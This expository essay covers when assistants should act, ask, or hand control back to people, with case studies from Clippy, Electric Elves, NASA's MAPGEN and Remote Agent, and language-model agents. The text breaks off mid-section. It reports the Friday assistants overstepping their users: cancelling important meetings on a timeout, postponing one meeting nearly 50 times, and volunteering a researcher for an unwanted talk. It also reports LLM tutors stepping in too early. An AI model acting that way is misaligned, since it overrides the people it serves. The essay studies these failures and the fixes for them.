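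The prototype estimated what the user needed and how likely she was to welcome help at that moment. Its evidence included searches through several menus, undone actions and sudden pauses. When the likelihood that she would welcome help passed a threshold, a small window offered it. She could raise or lower the threshold with a slider in the window.

Microsoft based the Office Assistant, the cartoon helper known to English-speaking users as Clippy, partly on this research and released it with Office 97. It covered thousands of possible goals but considered only users' most recent actions and kept no lasting profile of their skills. It also left out Lumière's method of deciding when to interrupt. Its Bayesian component inferred what users needed only when they asked for help. Separate, simple rules made the character appear with unrequested tips. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the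 researchers had worried these tips would distract people.

Clippy didn't decide by expected utility, so its poor reputation isn't evidence for or against that method. Horvitz's preferred design might have annoyed people less, but the reception of Office 97 can't show whether it would have.

### Testing the rule

LookOut had default values for the six utilities, which users could change, and it also let them set the two thresholds directly. A threshold is easier to set, but it implies a ratio of harm to benefit that the user may not have considered. If a machine can only act or do nothing, a threshold of 0.9 means that an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good. Hui and Boutilier, in *Who's Asking For Help?*, treat both people's needs and their preferences about interaction as uncertain.

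Those preferences depend on the situation. Across ten user studies, *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) found that people wanted an assistant to wait for a request during a quiz or a fact-check, but to act at once in an emergency. A question can also be worth less than a designer assumes. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), a proactive assistant for daily life, the 20 participants found some rival systems less useful because they often asked whether the user needed help instead of giving it. If a welcome question is worth 4 rather than 7 in the example above, the range in which the assistant should ask shrinks from 0.1–0.625 to about 0.14–0.45.

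The estimate of p can be wrong even when the classifier ranks every message in the right order. An estimate is well calibrated if, for example, the user wants the calendar for about 70% of the messages rated 0.7. Half of LookOut's training messages were relevant, but suppose that only one in ten is relevant in a real inbox. Unless the software corrects for the difference, a message that it rates at 0.7 has a true probability of about 0.21. With the utilities above, the assistant would act and lose 2.7 on average, whereas asking would have gained about 0.6. In their survey *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that accuracy on recorded data doesn't by itself predict whether an agent will help people in use.

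Learning from users doesn't necessarily correct the estimate. A program that counts every followed suggestion as a success can make the same mistake as Lumière's experts and raise its confidence in bad advice because people keep following it.

Rare disasters cause a different problem. Suppose that a booking very occasionally sends a confidential attachment to the wrong people, a loss of 10,000 on the same scale. Without such accidents, acting at p = 0.9 is worth 8.4 on average and asking 6.2. One accident in about 4,500 bookings would cancel that advantage, assuming that the user would have caught the mistake if asked. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 bookings would have about an 80% chance of containing no accident, and a designer who tuned the thresholds on that trial would probably never learn of the risk. If the accident happened once in 2,000 bookings, no value of p would justify acting.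 Even if the assistant were certain that the user wanted the meeting, acting would be worth 5 on average and asking 7.

Expected utility can account for the disaster if the designer includes it and knows how often it happens, but she seldom knows this for rare events. Tang and colleagues therefore rule out some actions before comparing values. An action must fall within permissions that the user has verifiably given and stay under a limit on severe risk. The agent then compares the actions that pass both tests with staying silent. It may not infer permission from the user's acceptance of earlier suggestions, so its authority stays separate from its confidence about what the user wants. The limit on severe risk is less reliable than the permission rule because someone still has to think of the harm and estimate its probability.

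The calculation above compares the three options at a single moment. Tang and colleagues treat help as a sequence of decisions, in which staying quiet has value because the machine can keep observing and may soon have more information. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can't continue without some piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. In a worked example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Asking is eventually worthwhile even when the penalty is very high, presumably because each failure makes the next search less likely to succeed.

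### Experiments with language-model assistants

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested unrequested help on 65 students. Each student programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions without being asked. All the versions ran on GPT-4o.

| Version | Minimum wait between offers | Suggestions per offer | Gain in tests passed over ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
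|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 20 seconds | 3 | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the edit | 20 seconds | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 5 seconds | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version did about as well on the tests as the one with previews, but fewer than half of its users wanted it, and students who had it called it distracting. The proactive versions could also see the student's code, which the ordinary chat couldn't, so some of the improvement may have come from that access rather than from the machine taking the initiative.

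*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared three programming assistants with 18 participants, who each did one task with each assistant. The first mostly waited for requests, the second also stepped in unasked, and the third was a version of the second that showed where it was working in the code. Participants took 19 to 20 seconds on average to make sense of each response from the two proactive assistants, compared with about 35 seconds for the first, but total task time didn't differ significantly. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.6, 4.6 and 3.8 on average, respectively, though the difference between the two proactive versions wasn't statistically significant.

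The proactive assistants stepped in 398 times. Participants engaged with 53.3% of these interventions and ignored or failed to notice 34.7%, while 12.1% disrupted their work. If the ignored interventions did no harm, the assistants did more good than harm overall only if a disruption was, on average, less than about 4.4 times as harmful as a successful intervention was helpful. Engagement may overstate success, though, since someone can respond to a suggestion without benefiting from it.

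Timing made a large difference. Participants took up 66.7% of the interventions that followed a run of the program, when they had a result to look at and expected a response. The designers had meant to step in when mental workload was low, but idleness was a poor cue because participants said they were usually thinking hard when they stopped typing for a long time. Lumière had treated a pause as a sign that help might be welcome, and Chen and colleagues' assistants made suggestions after five idle seconds. A pause can mean that someone is stuck, distracted or concentrating, and keyboard activity alone gives little indication of which.

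Language models also seem inclined to step in too soon. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models played a teacher who follows a simulated student's reasoning and may intervene at any step, and human participants did a similar job. The models intervened earlier and more often than the people did, and their feedback mostly gave the solution away. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which tests when an assistant should contribute to a group chat, also reports that models tend to speak early. In Horvitz's terms, a model in the teaching experiment could be right that the student wants the answer and still overrate the value of acting, because a student who gets the answer early loses the chance to work it out.

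## What should a machine do when the person does not answer?

Horvitz's rule treats asking the user as an option with a known value, which is reasonable when the user is at the screen where the question appears. If the question goes to a phone, the answer may take an hour or never come, and other people may also be waiting for it.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, ran into this problem with Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that helped run their research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, put her forward to give research talks, ordered her lunch, and posted her whereabouts on a web page. Friday could reach her at her workstation, on a mobile phone, or on a handheld computer that could also report her position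 by GPS.

### The first version of Electric Elves

At first, Friday learned from its user when to act alone. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions by itself in future. A standard learning algorithm turned her answers into two decision trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules. Friday used one tree to choose an action and the other to determine whether to take that action alone or leave the decision to her.

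When the second tree left a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for her reply, while her colleagues gathered in the meeting room and heard nothing. The researchers added a time limit: after five minutes without a reply, Friday acted on its own. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock it made some serious mistakes. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give.

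Scerri and colleagues thought the decision trees might eventually have learned to handle all these cases, but only with a very large amount of training data. The time limit was a separate fault, because Friday waited five minutes whether its user was at her desk or out of the building. It then acted alone regardless of how serious a mistake would be, from spoiling a lunch to offending a director.

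### Planning for silence

The researchers replaced the rules with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences that can include handing the decision to a person, taking it back, and changing the team's arrangements so that the decision can wait. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

In the notation for these strategies, H stands for the human, A for the software agent and D for a change to the deadline. The first version of Friday used H (ask and wait) and then H(5)A (ask, wait five minutes, act). A longer strategy is HDHA. Friday asks its user whether she will make the three o'clock meeting. If she hasn't replied by a certain time, it tells her colleagues that the meeting will start at a quarter past, and keeps waiting for her. If she still doesn't reply, it decides for itself. Because the agent can take control back, it is safer to ask someone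 who has good judgment but is hard to reach.

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each from four things: how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, what the delay costs the team, and what it costs to change the deadline. For the strategy HA, in which the machine takes control back at time T, the formula is:

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A − W(T)]

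Here f(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. Q_H is the value of the person's decision, Q_A is the value of the machine's, and W(t) is how much the team loses by going without a decision until time t. The integral covers cases where the person replies by time T, and the last term covers cases where she doesn't.

### A worked example

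Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 6. Her reply times average 30 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so a reply is equally likely in the next minute however long Friday has already waited. The loss per minute of waiting starts at zero and rises by 0.01 each minute, so the total loss after t minutes is W(t) = 0.005t².

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
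| Act at once | 6.0 |
| Ask, then act after 5 minutes | 6.5 |
| Ask, then act after about 13 minutes | 6.8 |
| Ask, then act after 30 minutes | 6.2 |
| Ask, then act after an hour | 4.1 |
| Ask and wait without limit | 1.0 |

Waiting without limit does badly because a few waits are very long. The penalty for a two-hour wait is 72. Fewer than 2% of waits last longer than that, but they lower the average considerably.

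Friday should take control back when waiting another minute would lose more than it is expected to gain. The chance of a reply in that minute is about 1/30, and the user's decision is worth 4 more than Friday's, so the expected gain is about 0.13. The loss from delay at minute T is 0.01T, which equals the expected gain at T = 13.3. With this strategy, the user answers in time in only 36% of cases, and Friday makes the decision in the other 64%.

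A time limit makes sense because each minute of waiting brings a larger loss than the last. If the loss were always 0.1 a minute, the gain of 0.13 would always be larger, and Friday should wait for as long as it took. If the loss were always 0.2, Friday should never ask. Scerri and colleagues conclude more generally that if losses don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, a machine that has handed over a decision should never take it back.

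Friday can improve on 6.8 by postponing the meeting. Suppose it does so after 13.3 minutes, which returns the loss per minute to zero. Because the waits are exponential, the time already spent waiting doesn't change the expected remaining wait. Friday would therefore be back at the start, with a strategy worth about 6.77 instead of a decision worth 6, so postponing is worthwhile if the group loses less than 0.77 by it. But if that loss stayed at 0.5, the same calculation would favour postponing every time until the user replied, much like the assistant that delayed a meeting almost 50 times. In the new version, the researchers accounted for the growing annoyance of repeated delays and ruled out a fourth postponement.

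Scerri and colleagues found that postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. If the user is very unlikely to answer, giving Friday extra time achieves little, and if she is about to answer anyway, postponing is unnecessary.

### How the software chooses a strategy

Friday could not use one fixed strategy, because its user moved around and some meetings mattered more than others. It chose a strategy using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward or penalty for each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, so the state has to include anything from the past that matters, such as the number of earlier postponements.

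The solution is a policy, which gives the best action for every state. The software finds it using value iteration. It starts with a rough value for each state, then recalculates that value from the reward for the best available action and the average value of the states that could follow. It repeats this until the values barely change.

In the worked example, the states could be the minutes since Friday asked. At minute 10, waiting another minute loses 0.105 and gains about 0.13, so the policy is to wait. At minute 14, it loses 0.145, so the policy is to act. Modeling a real meeting took about 2,800 states, each combining the time, the user's location, any reply, and the status of the meeting. Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting by various lengths of time, cancel it, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. In one policy, it asked the user, waited, and then postponed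 the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

The calculation includes later consequences, so it can show that one long postponement is better than several short ones. It also assigns a large penalty to wrongly cancelling a meeting, so Friday asks before it cancels an important one.

### What happened in use

Between June and December 2000, about ten people used Electric Elves heavily, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were late or didn't take place, and Friday usually made at least half of the changes itself. The assistants also ran seven auctions to choose speakers for the group's research meetings. The software picked the speaker in five, and a person picked in the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

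Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated any of the four serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is good evidence that the new version fixed the known faults, but weaker evidence that Friday made good decisions in general, because the users included the designers and the researchers had no independent measure of the best decision.

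The researchers also used the mathematics to identify where they could do without a Markov decision process. Conditions varied little from one auction to the next, so they replaced the general program with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then took over. In the records of three auctions, the original program had closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left. The simple version would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

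To see whether longer strategies were useful outside their own office, the researchers generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best judge and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually to give that judge a brief chance and then take over. Longer strategies were most useful between these extremes. The 70% figure depends on the set-up, though, because in every team the harm from waiting grew exponentially and one member could always answer at once, but less well than the others.

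In another simulation, the researchers varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting. Friday asked its user most often when the penalty was moderate. When the penalty was low, Friday could reschedule without much risk, and when it was very high, Friday could safely decide not to.

### What the model needs to know

Reply times are the easiest of the model's inputs to measure, but they vary widely. Friday's users took an average of about five minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld computer, and two days to decide whether they wanted to give a talk. With the other numbers from the worked example unchanged, Friday should wait up to 80 minutes for a user who takes five minutes on average, but less than seven minutes for one who takes an hour. If Friday assumed an average of 30 minutes when the real average was two hours, asking and taking over after 13 minutes would be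 worth about 5.6, less than never asking.

The 80-minute figure also shows a weakness of the exponential distribution. Someone who usually replies in five minutes and has been silent for forty has probably left her desk. Suppose that at first she is equally likely to be at her desk, where replies take five minutes on average, or away, where they take an hour. After 15 minutes of silence, the probability that she is at her desk has fallen to about 6%. Friday reduced this problem by tracking its users' locations and changing its policy as they moved. An assistant that can't do this has to use the length of the silence to estimate whether the user is away.

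Misjudging the quality of the machine's decision can do much more harm. If Friday's decision is really worth −20, perhaps because it is about to cancel on the director, taking over after 13 minutes gives an average of about −10, whereas waiting without limit still gives 1. Scerri and colleagues also assumed that a user who replied would be right. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) point out in *RIAACT* that in simulated disaster responses, human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse. The person may see the whole disaster but lack accurate, timely information about what each agent is facing. Even a machine that can estimate when such advice is bad needs a rule about whether it has the authority to overrule the person, and the expected-utility model doesn't supply one.

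Even with accurate estimates, the machine's utilities may not match the group's. Friday's users lost some privacy when it posted their locations, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The reward function counted the time colleagues spent waiting but had no term for either effect. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on the project, lists privacy and social norms among the issues the researchers hadn't anticipated. The interests of users and colleagues can also conflict, since Friday's questions interrupt the user while her colleagues wait. The designers had to choose how much weight to give each.

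Users could override some of these choices by setting hard constraints. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes four types, which forbid or require certain behaviour. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings into their lunch hour, and some required it to ask them in certain situations. The software looked for a policy that satisfied these constraints before it compared expected utilities, and it also ruled out earlier steps that could lead to a forbidden state. Ten constraints combined from different users eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 possible states. A constraint can protect a user's preference that the designers weighted wrongly, but someone has to think of the constraint beforehand.

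The model also treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a person who receives many questions at once will probably take longer to answer each one, so one machine's question can change the reply times that another machine relies on. They also suggest that if an action is reversible, the machine could decide and let the user undo it later. In the worked example, Friday could then announce its guess at once, and the user's colleagues could use it while they waited for her correction.

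## How do people and planning software build a plan together?

The assistants in Electric Elves dealt with one decision at a time, and at any moment either the user or her Friday controlled it. A plan is harder to divide this way. In a Mars rover's plan for the day, many activities compete for the same hours and battery, so moving one may also move others.

In the standard design for an automated planner, an operator enters a starting situation and a goal, and the program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The program can track far more detail than a person, but it needs a complete statement of the goal. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), in *TRAINS-95*, argued that people who manage transport or military operations can't supply one. Their preferences change as they work, they may reject a plan without saying why, and they often find out which facts matter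 only after they have started planning.

NASA's planners had the same difficulty with the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that scientists had views on which observations would be least harmful to cut when energy ran short. Planners also cared about how a plan used energy over the day and how hard it would be to turn into commands. The software team thought it infeasible to write all of this down formally.

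Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott set out an approach in *Issues in the Development of Human-Computer Mixed-Initiative Planning* (1996) in which a person and an automated planner work on the same plan together. The preface to the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005), part of the ICAPS conference on automated planning, says the aim is to create joint systems that perform better than people or computers alone.

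### TRAINS and TRIPS

In TRAINS-95, one of the Rochester planning assistants, the user saw a map of cities and rail lines and had to get several trains to their destinations. She could speak, type or click. Ferguson and colleagues deliberately built a poor route planner, although a perfect one would have been easy to build. It could plan only stretches of fewer than four hops between cities, and it picked its routes at random. They doubted that anyone would ever build a perfect planner for a realistic job, and they wanted users to have to work around the program's limits.

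In one recorded dialogue, the user sends a train from Chicago to Detroit. The system draws a route through Toledo and warns that bad weather there will add five hours. "That's ok," the user replies, though nothing in the stated goal implied that such a delay was acceptable. The user then asks for a route from Atlanta to Syracuse, which is too long for the planner, so the system asks which way to go. The user suggests going through Charleston and Pittsburgh, learns that this route runs into construction in Cincinnati, and switches to Charleston and Buffalo.

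Ferguson and colleagues describe this kind of planning as a cycle of four steps. The user and the system settle on a goal to work on and collect constraints on the solution. The system then proposes a solution as soon as it can produce one efficiently, and the user accepts or corrects it. Many planning programs of the time instead put off each commitment for as long as possible. Ferguson's group at Rochester thought that correcting a poor plan would be easier than explaining a perfect one, especially when the computer kept misrecognizing the user's speech.

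The group also analysed an hour of recordings in which two people solved problems together. Of their utterances, 23% suggested actions for the plan, 25% evaluated or compared options, 13% established the state of the world, and 13% clarified or confirmed what someone had said. This informal analysis of a small sample suggests that a program that only generates sequences of actions would contribute to less than a quarter of the conversation.

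Sixteen students who had never used TRAINS-95 then attempted five tasks each. They took 68% as long when they spoke as when they typed, and the routes were about equally good. They failed to meet the goals in 7 of the 80 tasks, always while speaking. In three of these, the student misunderstood what the system had done and stopped too early. In the other four, the student rejected an inefficient route and the system misheard the rejection as acceptance. It then treated each attempt to improve the route as a request to extend it, and the train overshot its destination.

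The next version, TRAINS-96, added realistic distances and was supposed to make routes easier to change. For *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, Stent and Allen (1997) tested it on 16 people and analysed 64 dialogues. Excluding dialogues in which the system crashed, users missed their goals in 17. In seven of those 17, the user met every goal but then damaged the plan while trying to improve a route. One participant met the goals of a task in two minutes, then spent almost seven more trying to change one route. Users would phrase a request five or six ways and the system would still reject it. A software bug caused some of this trouble. One participant suggested letting users lock a finished route.

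Stent and Allen had set out to test two other things, a more tolerant way of interpreting garbled sentences and a display of the words the computer had recognized. Neither made a statistically significant difference, partly because the time users spent changing routes far outweighed any other effect. Both Rochester trials measured how long users took and how good their final routes were, but neither compared the results with those of a person or planning software working alone. The trials therefore can't show whether planning together produced better plans.

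TRIPS, the successor to TRAINS, gave users harder tasks, such as evacuating the fictitious island of Pacifica. *The Pacifica Domain* (Ferguson and Allen, 1998) explains that the difficulty could be adjusted by changing the vehicles, the roads or the number of people, up to problems that TRIPS could not solve on its own. Allen and Ferguson (2002) concluded that a planner for such work can't rely on a fixed order of search, because the user may turn to any part of the problem next. It must also be able to build and check plans that it could not have produced without human direction.

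### How MAPGEN planned a day on Mars

Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, and NASA wanted to send each of them new commands every sol, or Martian day, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. MAPGEN, a program that Bresina's team at NASA's Ames Research Center helped build, became a required part of preparing those commands. Mission planners had traditionally written plans by hand and used software mainly to simulate them and detect broken rules.

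The team on Earth had 19.5 hours for each cycle. The team first studied the data from the previous sol to determine the rover's state and surroundings. Scientists then chose their observations for the next sol. At this stage they knew only roughly how much energy and time would be available, so mission staff encouraged them to request more than the rover could do to avoid leaving any unused.

An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner then used MAPGEN to combine these requests with engineering tasks, such as testing a heater. The plan had to obey the flight rules for operating the rover safely, which might, for example, forbid it to move its arm while driving. The operator presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticized it and usually asked for only small changes, if any. Other staff then turned the approved plan into detailed commands,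 checked them and sent them to Mars. The rover's own computer made few decisions beyond some obstacle avoidance.

MAPGEN joined two existing programs. One was a plan editor that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used on earlier missions and that this mission required the team to keep. It displayed activities on a timeline and could report a broken rule but not help to repair it. The other was EUROPA, a planner from Ames that reasoned about constraints. The team also added a separate editor for "daily constraints", which scientists needed for particular observations. For example, measurements of the haze in the atmosphere might have to be at least 30 minutes apart.

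### Flexible plans and the constrained move

EUROPA could store an activity's start time as a variable rather than a fixed time, together with the constraints that linked it to other times. A set of such variables and constraints is called a simple temporal network, and a plan whose times remain open is called a flexible plan. The plan on the operator's screen was one of many schedules that satisfied the constraints.

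Suppose that a rover must take two 10-minute readings between 10:00 and 11:30, with at least 30 minutes between the end of the first and the start of the second. Let *a* and *b* be the two start times, in minutes after 10:00. The constraints are:

a ≥ 0  
b ≥ a + 10 + 30  
b + 10 ≤ 90

The first two constraints give b ≥ 40, because the second reading can't start until 40 minutes after the earliest possible start of the first. The third gives b ≤ 80, so a ≤ 40. A computer finds these limits by applying each constraint to the current ranges and repeating until the ranges stop changing, which takes little time even in a large network.

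| Stage | First reading may start | Second reading may start |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall window applied | 10:00–11:20 | 10:00–11:20 |
| Gap applied as well | 10:00–10:40 | 10:40–11:20 |
| User drags the first reading to 10:20 | 10:20 | 11:00–11:20 |

Each of the times in a computed range belongs to at least one valid schedule, but two such times may not work together. For instance, either reading may start at 10:40, but they can't both start then on the same day. The program therefore has to recalculate the remaining ranges whenever someone sets a value.

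MAPGEN used these ranges in what its designers called a constrained move. While the operator dragged an activity along the timeline, the program kept it within its permitted range. In the example, she could not drag the first reading beyond 10:40. When she released it, MAPGEN shifted any other activities that had to move.

The third row of the table still leaves 20 minutes of choice for the second reading. MAPGEN settled such choices by keeping the plan as close as possible to what the operator already had. A second reading at 10:40 would move to 11:00, the nearest valid time, while one at 11:10 would stay there. To do this, MAPGEN kept a reference schedule of preferred times and updated it as the plan changed. This schedule did not have to obey the constraints, so an operator could sketch a plan that broke some of them and ask the software for a valid plan close to it.

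Some constraints don't fit into a simple temporal network because they contain an "or". If the rover can't drive and move its arm at once, either the drive or the arm movement must come first. The planner had to choose an order and record it as an extra constraint. During an ordinary constrained move, an activity would then push the other one ahead of it instead of passing it. The designers added a "super-move" to let operators reverse the order by suspending the planner's ordering choices until they released the activity. Suppose the planner had also chosen the order of the two readings, and the second was at 10:40. The operator could use a super-move to drag the first reading to 11:10, and the second would shift to 10:30, leaving exactly 30 minutes between them.

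### Why operators rarely used "plan all"

Operators could choose how much of the planning to leave to MAPGEN. They kept requests that were not yet in the plan in a list called the hopper, and had three commands for adding them:

| Command | What the operator chose | What MAPGEN did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing further | Built a plan with as much science as possible |
| Plan selected goals | A set of requests | Fitted them into the existing plan |
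| Place selected goals | One activity and a rough time | Fitted it in as close to that time as possible |

"Plan all" produced plans with close to the maximum possible number of observations, the measure its designers had given it. But Bresina and colleagues report that operators rarely used it, because the plans had no intuitive structure and were hard to explain at the approval meeting. In early tests, operators had already found a complete automatic plan too difficult to analyse in the time available. These plans were also often worse on preferences that nobody had encoded.

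Operators mostly used "plan selected goals" instead of "plan all". They added a few observations at a time, checking and adjusting the plan before adding more. The final plan was similar to the one "plan all" would have produced, but the operators had followed how it was built and could defend it. They also had a complete plan available at almost any point, which was useful when time was short.

Operators chose a slower method that gave much the same final plan, which supports the designers' view that understanding mattered. But the evidence comes from the developers' observations, without counts of how often anyone used each command. It also doesn't separate the difficulty of explaining the automatic plans from faults in the plans themselves, such as a measurement scheduled at a bad time of day. Better explanations would have helped only with the first problem.

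MAPGEN took some initiative by enforcing constraints unprompted, but it never prompted the operator for help and built new parts of the plan only on command. People kept authority over the plan, and the operator who had to sign it had a practical reason to keep the software's contributions small enough to check.

### What operators could not tell MAPGEN, or find out from it

MAPGEN's developers thought its most serious shortcoming was that it could not explain its failures well. An operator might try to add an observation and learn only that it would not fit. MAPGEN could produce a "nogood", a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold together, which is useful for a small problem. If the example had three readings and 35-minute gaps, they would need 100 minutes in a 90-minute window. The nogood would consist of the start and end of the window, the three durations and the two gaps, and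 it would be easy to see which constraints could be relaxed.

On the Mars mission, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints. Many came from the small steps in each activity, and others from the planner's earlier ordering choices, which the operator had never seen. Operators found nogoods helpful when editing the scientists' constraints, but only the developers used them to work on plans, and then only for debugging. The developers later found ways to merge related constraints, which typically shortened a nogood by a factor of ten. That would still leave dozens of items in the worst cases, so they proposed a summary that the operator could expand where she needed more detail.

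Operators also had few ways to express a preference. Scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but they could not ask for the widest spacing that would fit. In the two-reading example, MAPGEN would treat starts at 10:00 and 10:40 as no worse than starts at 10:00 and 11:20, even if the scientists much preferred the second pair. An operator could work around this by repeatedly tightening and relaxing the constraints, but that took too long. The same problem affected energy, where a battery level might be safe but lower than the team would like.

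MAPGEN kept the plan valid at all times, which made the constrained move possible. Operators sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while they rearranged the plan, a common way of working, but MAPGEN didn't allow it. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never had the chance to build it.

Users also wanted to protect part of a plan from changes, like the TRAINS-96 participant who wanted to lock a route. Keeping changes minimal only partly met this need, because even the smallest valid adjustment might affect the activity the operator cared about most. Users would also have liked to ask about trade-offs, such as what they would have to drop to let the rover drive further.

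Despite these faults, both rover teams were still using the system for their plans after more than two years (Bresina and Morris, 2007, *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*). Lessons from it also influenced the design of M-SLICE, a planning system for NASA's next rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory.

### Planning with language-model agents

An AI agent built on a language model can write a plan in ordinary English, and its user can edit the plan without learning a special notation. This removes much of the difficulty TRAINS had in understanding requests for changes, but the user may still miss what needs changing.

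In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied whether participants could take part in planning and in execution. The agent worked well when the plan was good and the user stepped in where necessary during execution. But participants readily trusted plans that merely looked plausible. MAPGEN's operators, by contrast, distrusted a finished plan that they could not follow, perhaps because they were trained and would have to defend it to colleagues.

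*Cocoa*, by Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), is closer to the way those operators chose to work. It helps scientists with research tasks and puts the agent's plan in a shared document. A scientist can rewrite the steps, assign each one to herself or the agent, and correct the result of one step before the next uses it. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, participants found Cocoa easier to steer than a strong chat assistant and about as easy to use. Seven researchers also tried it on their own projects and valued being able to switch between planning and execution. These studies mainly provide evidence about control and are too small to show whether the research itself improved.

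Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an agent that works mostly through a web browser, also lets its user edit the plan beforehand and interrupt or take over during the work. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model that had extra information about each task. The improvement shows that the agent could make use of help from a better-informed user, but it is little evidence of how well real people find errors in a plan. The percentages also reflect the models of early 2025.

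A plan in English also lacks the network of constraints that made MAPGEN's edits safe. Suppose an agent plans to reserve a room for Thursday, invite the guests and order lunch for the same day, and the user then moves the reservation to Friday. A constraint network with a rule that the room and the lunch must be on the same day would move the lunch too. When the plan is just a list of sentences, the lunch stays on Thursday unless the model or the user changes it.

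## How much authority have space missions given to software?

MAPGEN helped people on Earth write a plan, which they approved before sending it to the rover. After that, nobody could supervise the rover closely, because a radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). In December 2025, when the signal took about 20 minutes, the rover Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. If an operator had spotted a hazard in a picture from that drive, her order to stop would have arrived about 40 minutes after the rover took the picture. At its average speed, the rover would have driven about another 65 metres by then.

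Contact with a spacecraft is scarce because many missions share NASA's large antennas, and the spacecraft may have to turn its antenna away from Earth to point a camera. Mission staff therefore have to settle in advance what the software may decide. They can tell the spacecraft to take a few steps and then wait for instructions, which is slow. They can send a list of commands with a fixed time for each, which wastes time if a job finishes early and may fail if conditions change. Or they can send a goal and let the software choose the commands.

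### How Remote Agent turned a goal into commands

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent command Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998 to test new technologies. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three main parts. A planner worked out which tasks would achieve the goals and when to do them. An executive issued commands to carry out the plan. Livingstone diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All three used models of the spacecraft's parts and the rules for operating them, so engineers did not have to write separate instructions for every situation.

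One of the goals was to spend an hour a day on working out the probe's orbit. Remote Agent turned it into commands as follows:

1. A small program called the mission manager selected the goals for the next few days and passed them to the planner.
2. The planner's model specified that this goal required pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner asked the navigation software which ones to use.
3. The planner scheduled the pictures for a time when the engine was off. If the camera was pointing the wrong way, it also scheduled a turn.
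4. The executive broke each task into smaller steps and sent the commands one at a time, checking that the camera stayed on.
5. After each command, Livingstone compared the sensor readings with those its model predicted.

If the readings were not as expected, Livingstone inferred which part had most probably failed and recommended the simplest repair, such as resetting a device. The executive tried the repair while keeping the plan in force. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan from the planner that allowed for the broken part. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's processor.

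Remote Agent had authority over only part of the spacecraft, including the ion engine, the camera and the direction the probe pointed. The ordinary flight software kept its own fault protection, which would shut down Remote Agent if it didn't resolve a fault quickly enough. Controllers on Earth could also disable it with one command. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues say that this tight control helped persuade the mission's managers that they could easily take back the spacecraft.

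### The plan to grant autonomy in stages

Remote Agent could run at six levels of autonomy, which differed in how much of the planning people did on Earth:

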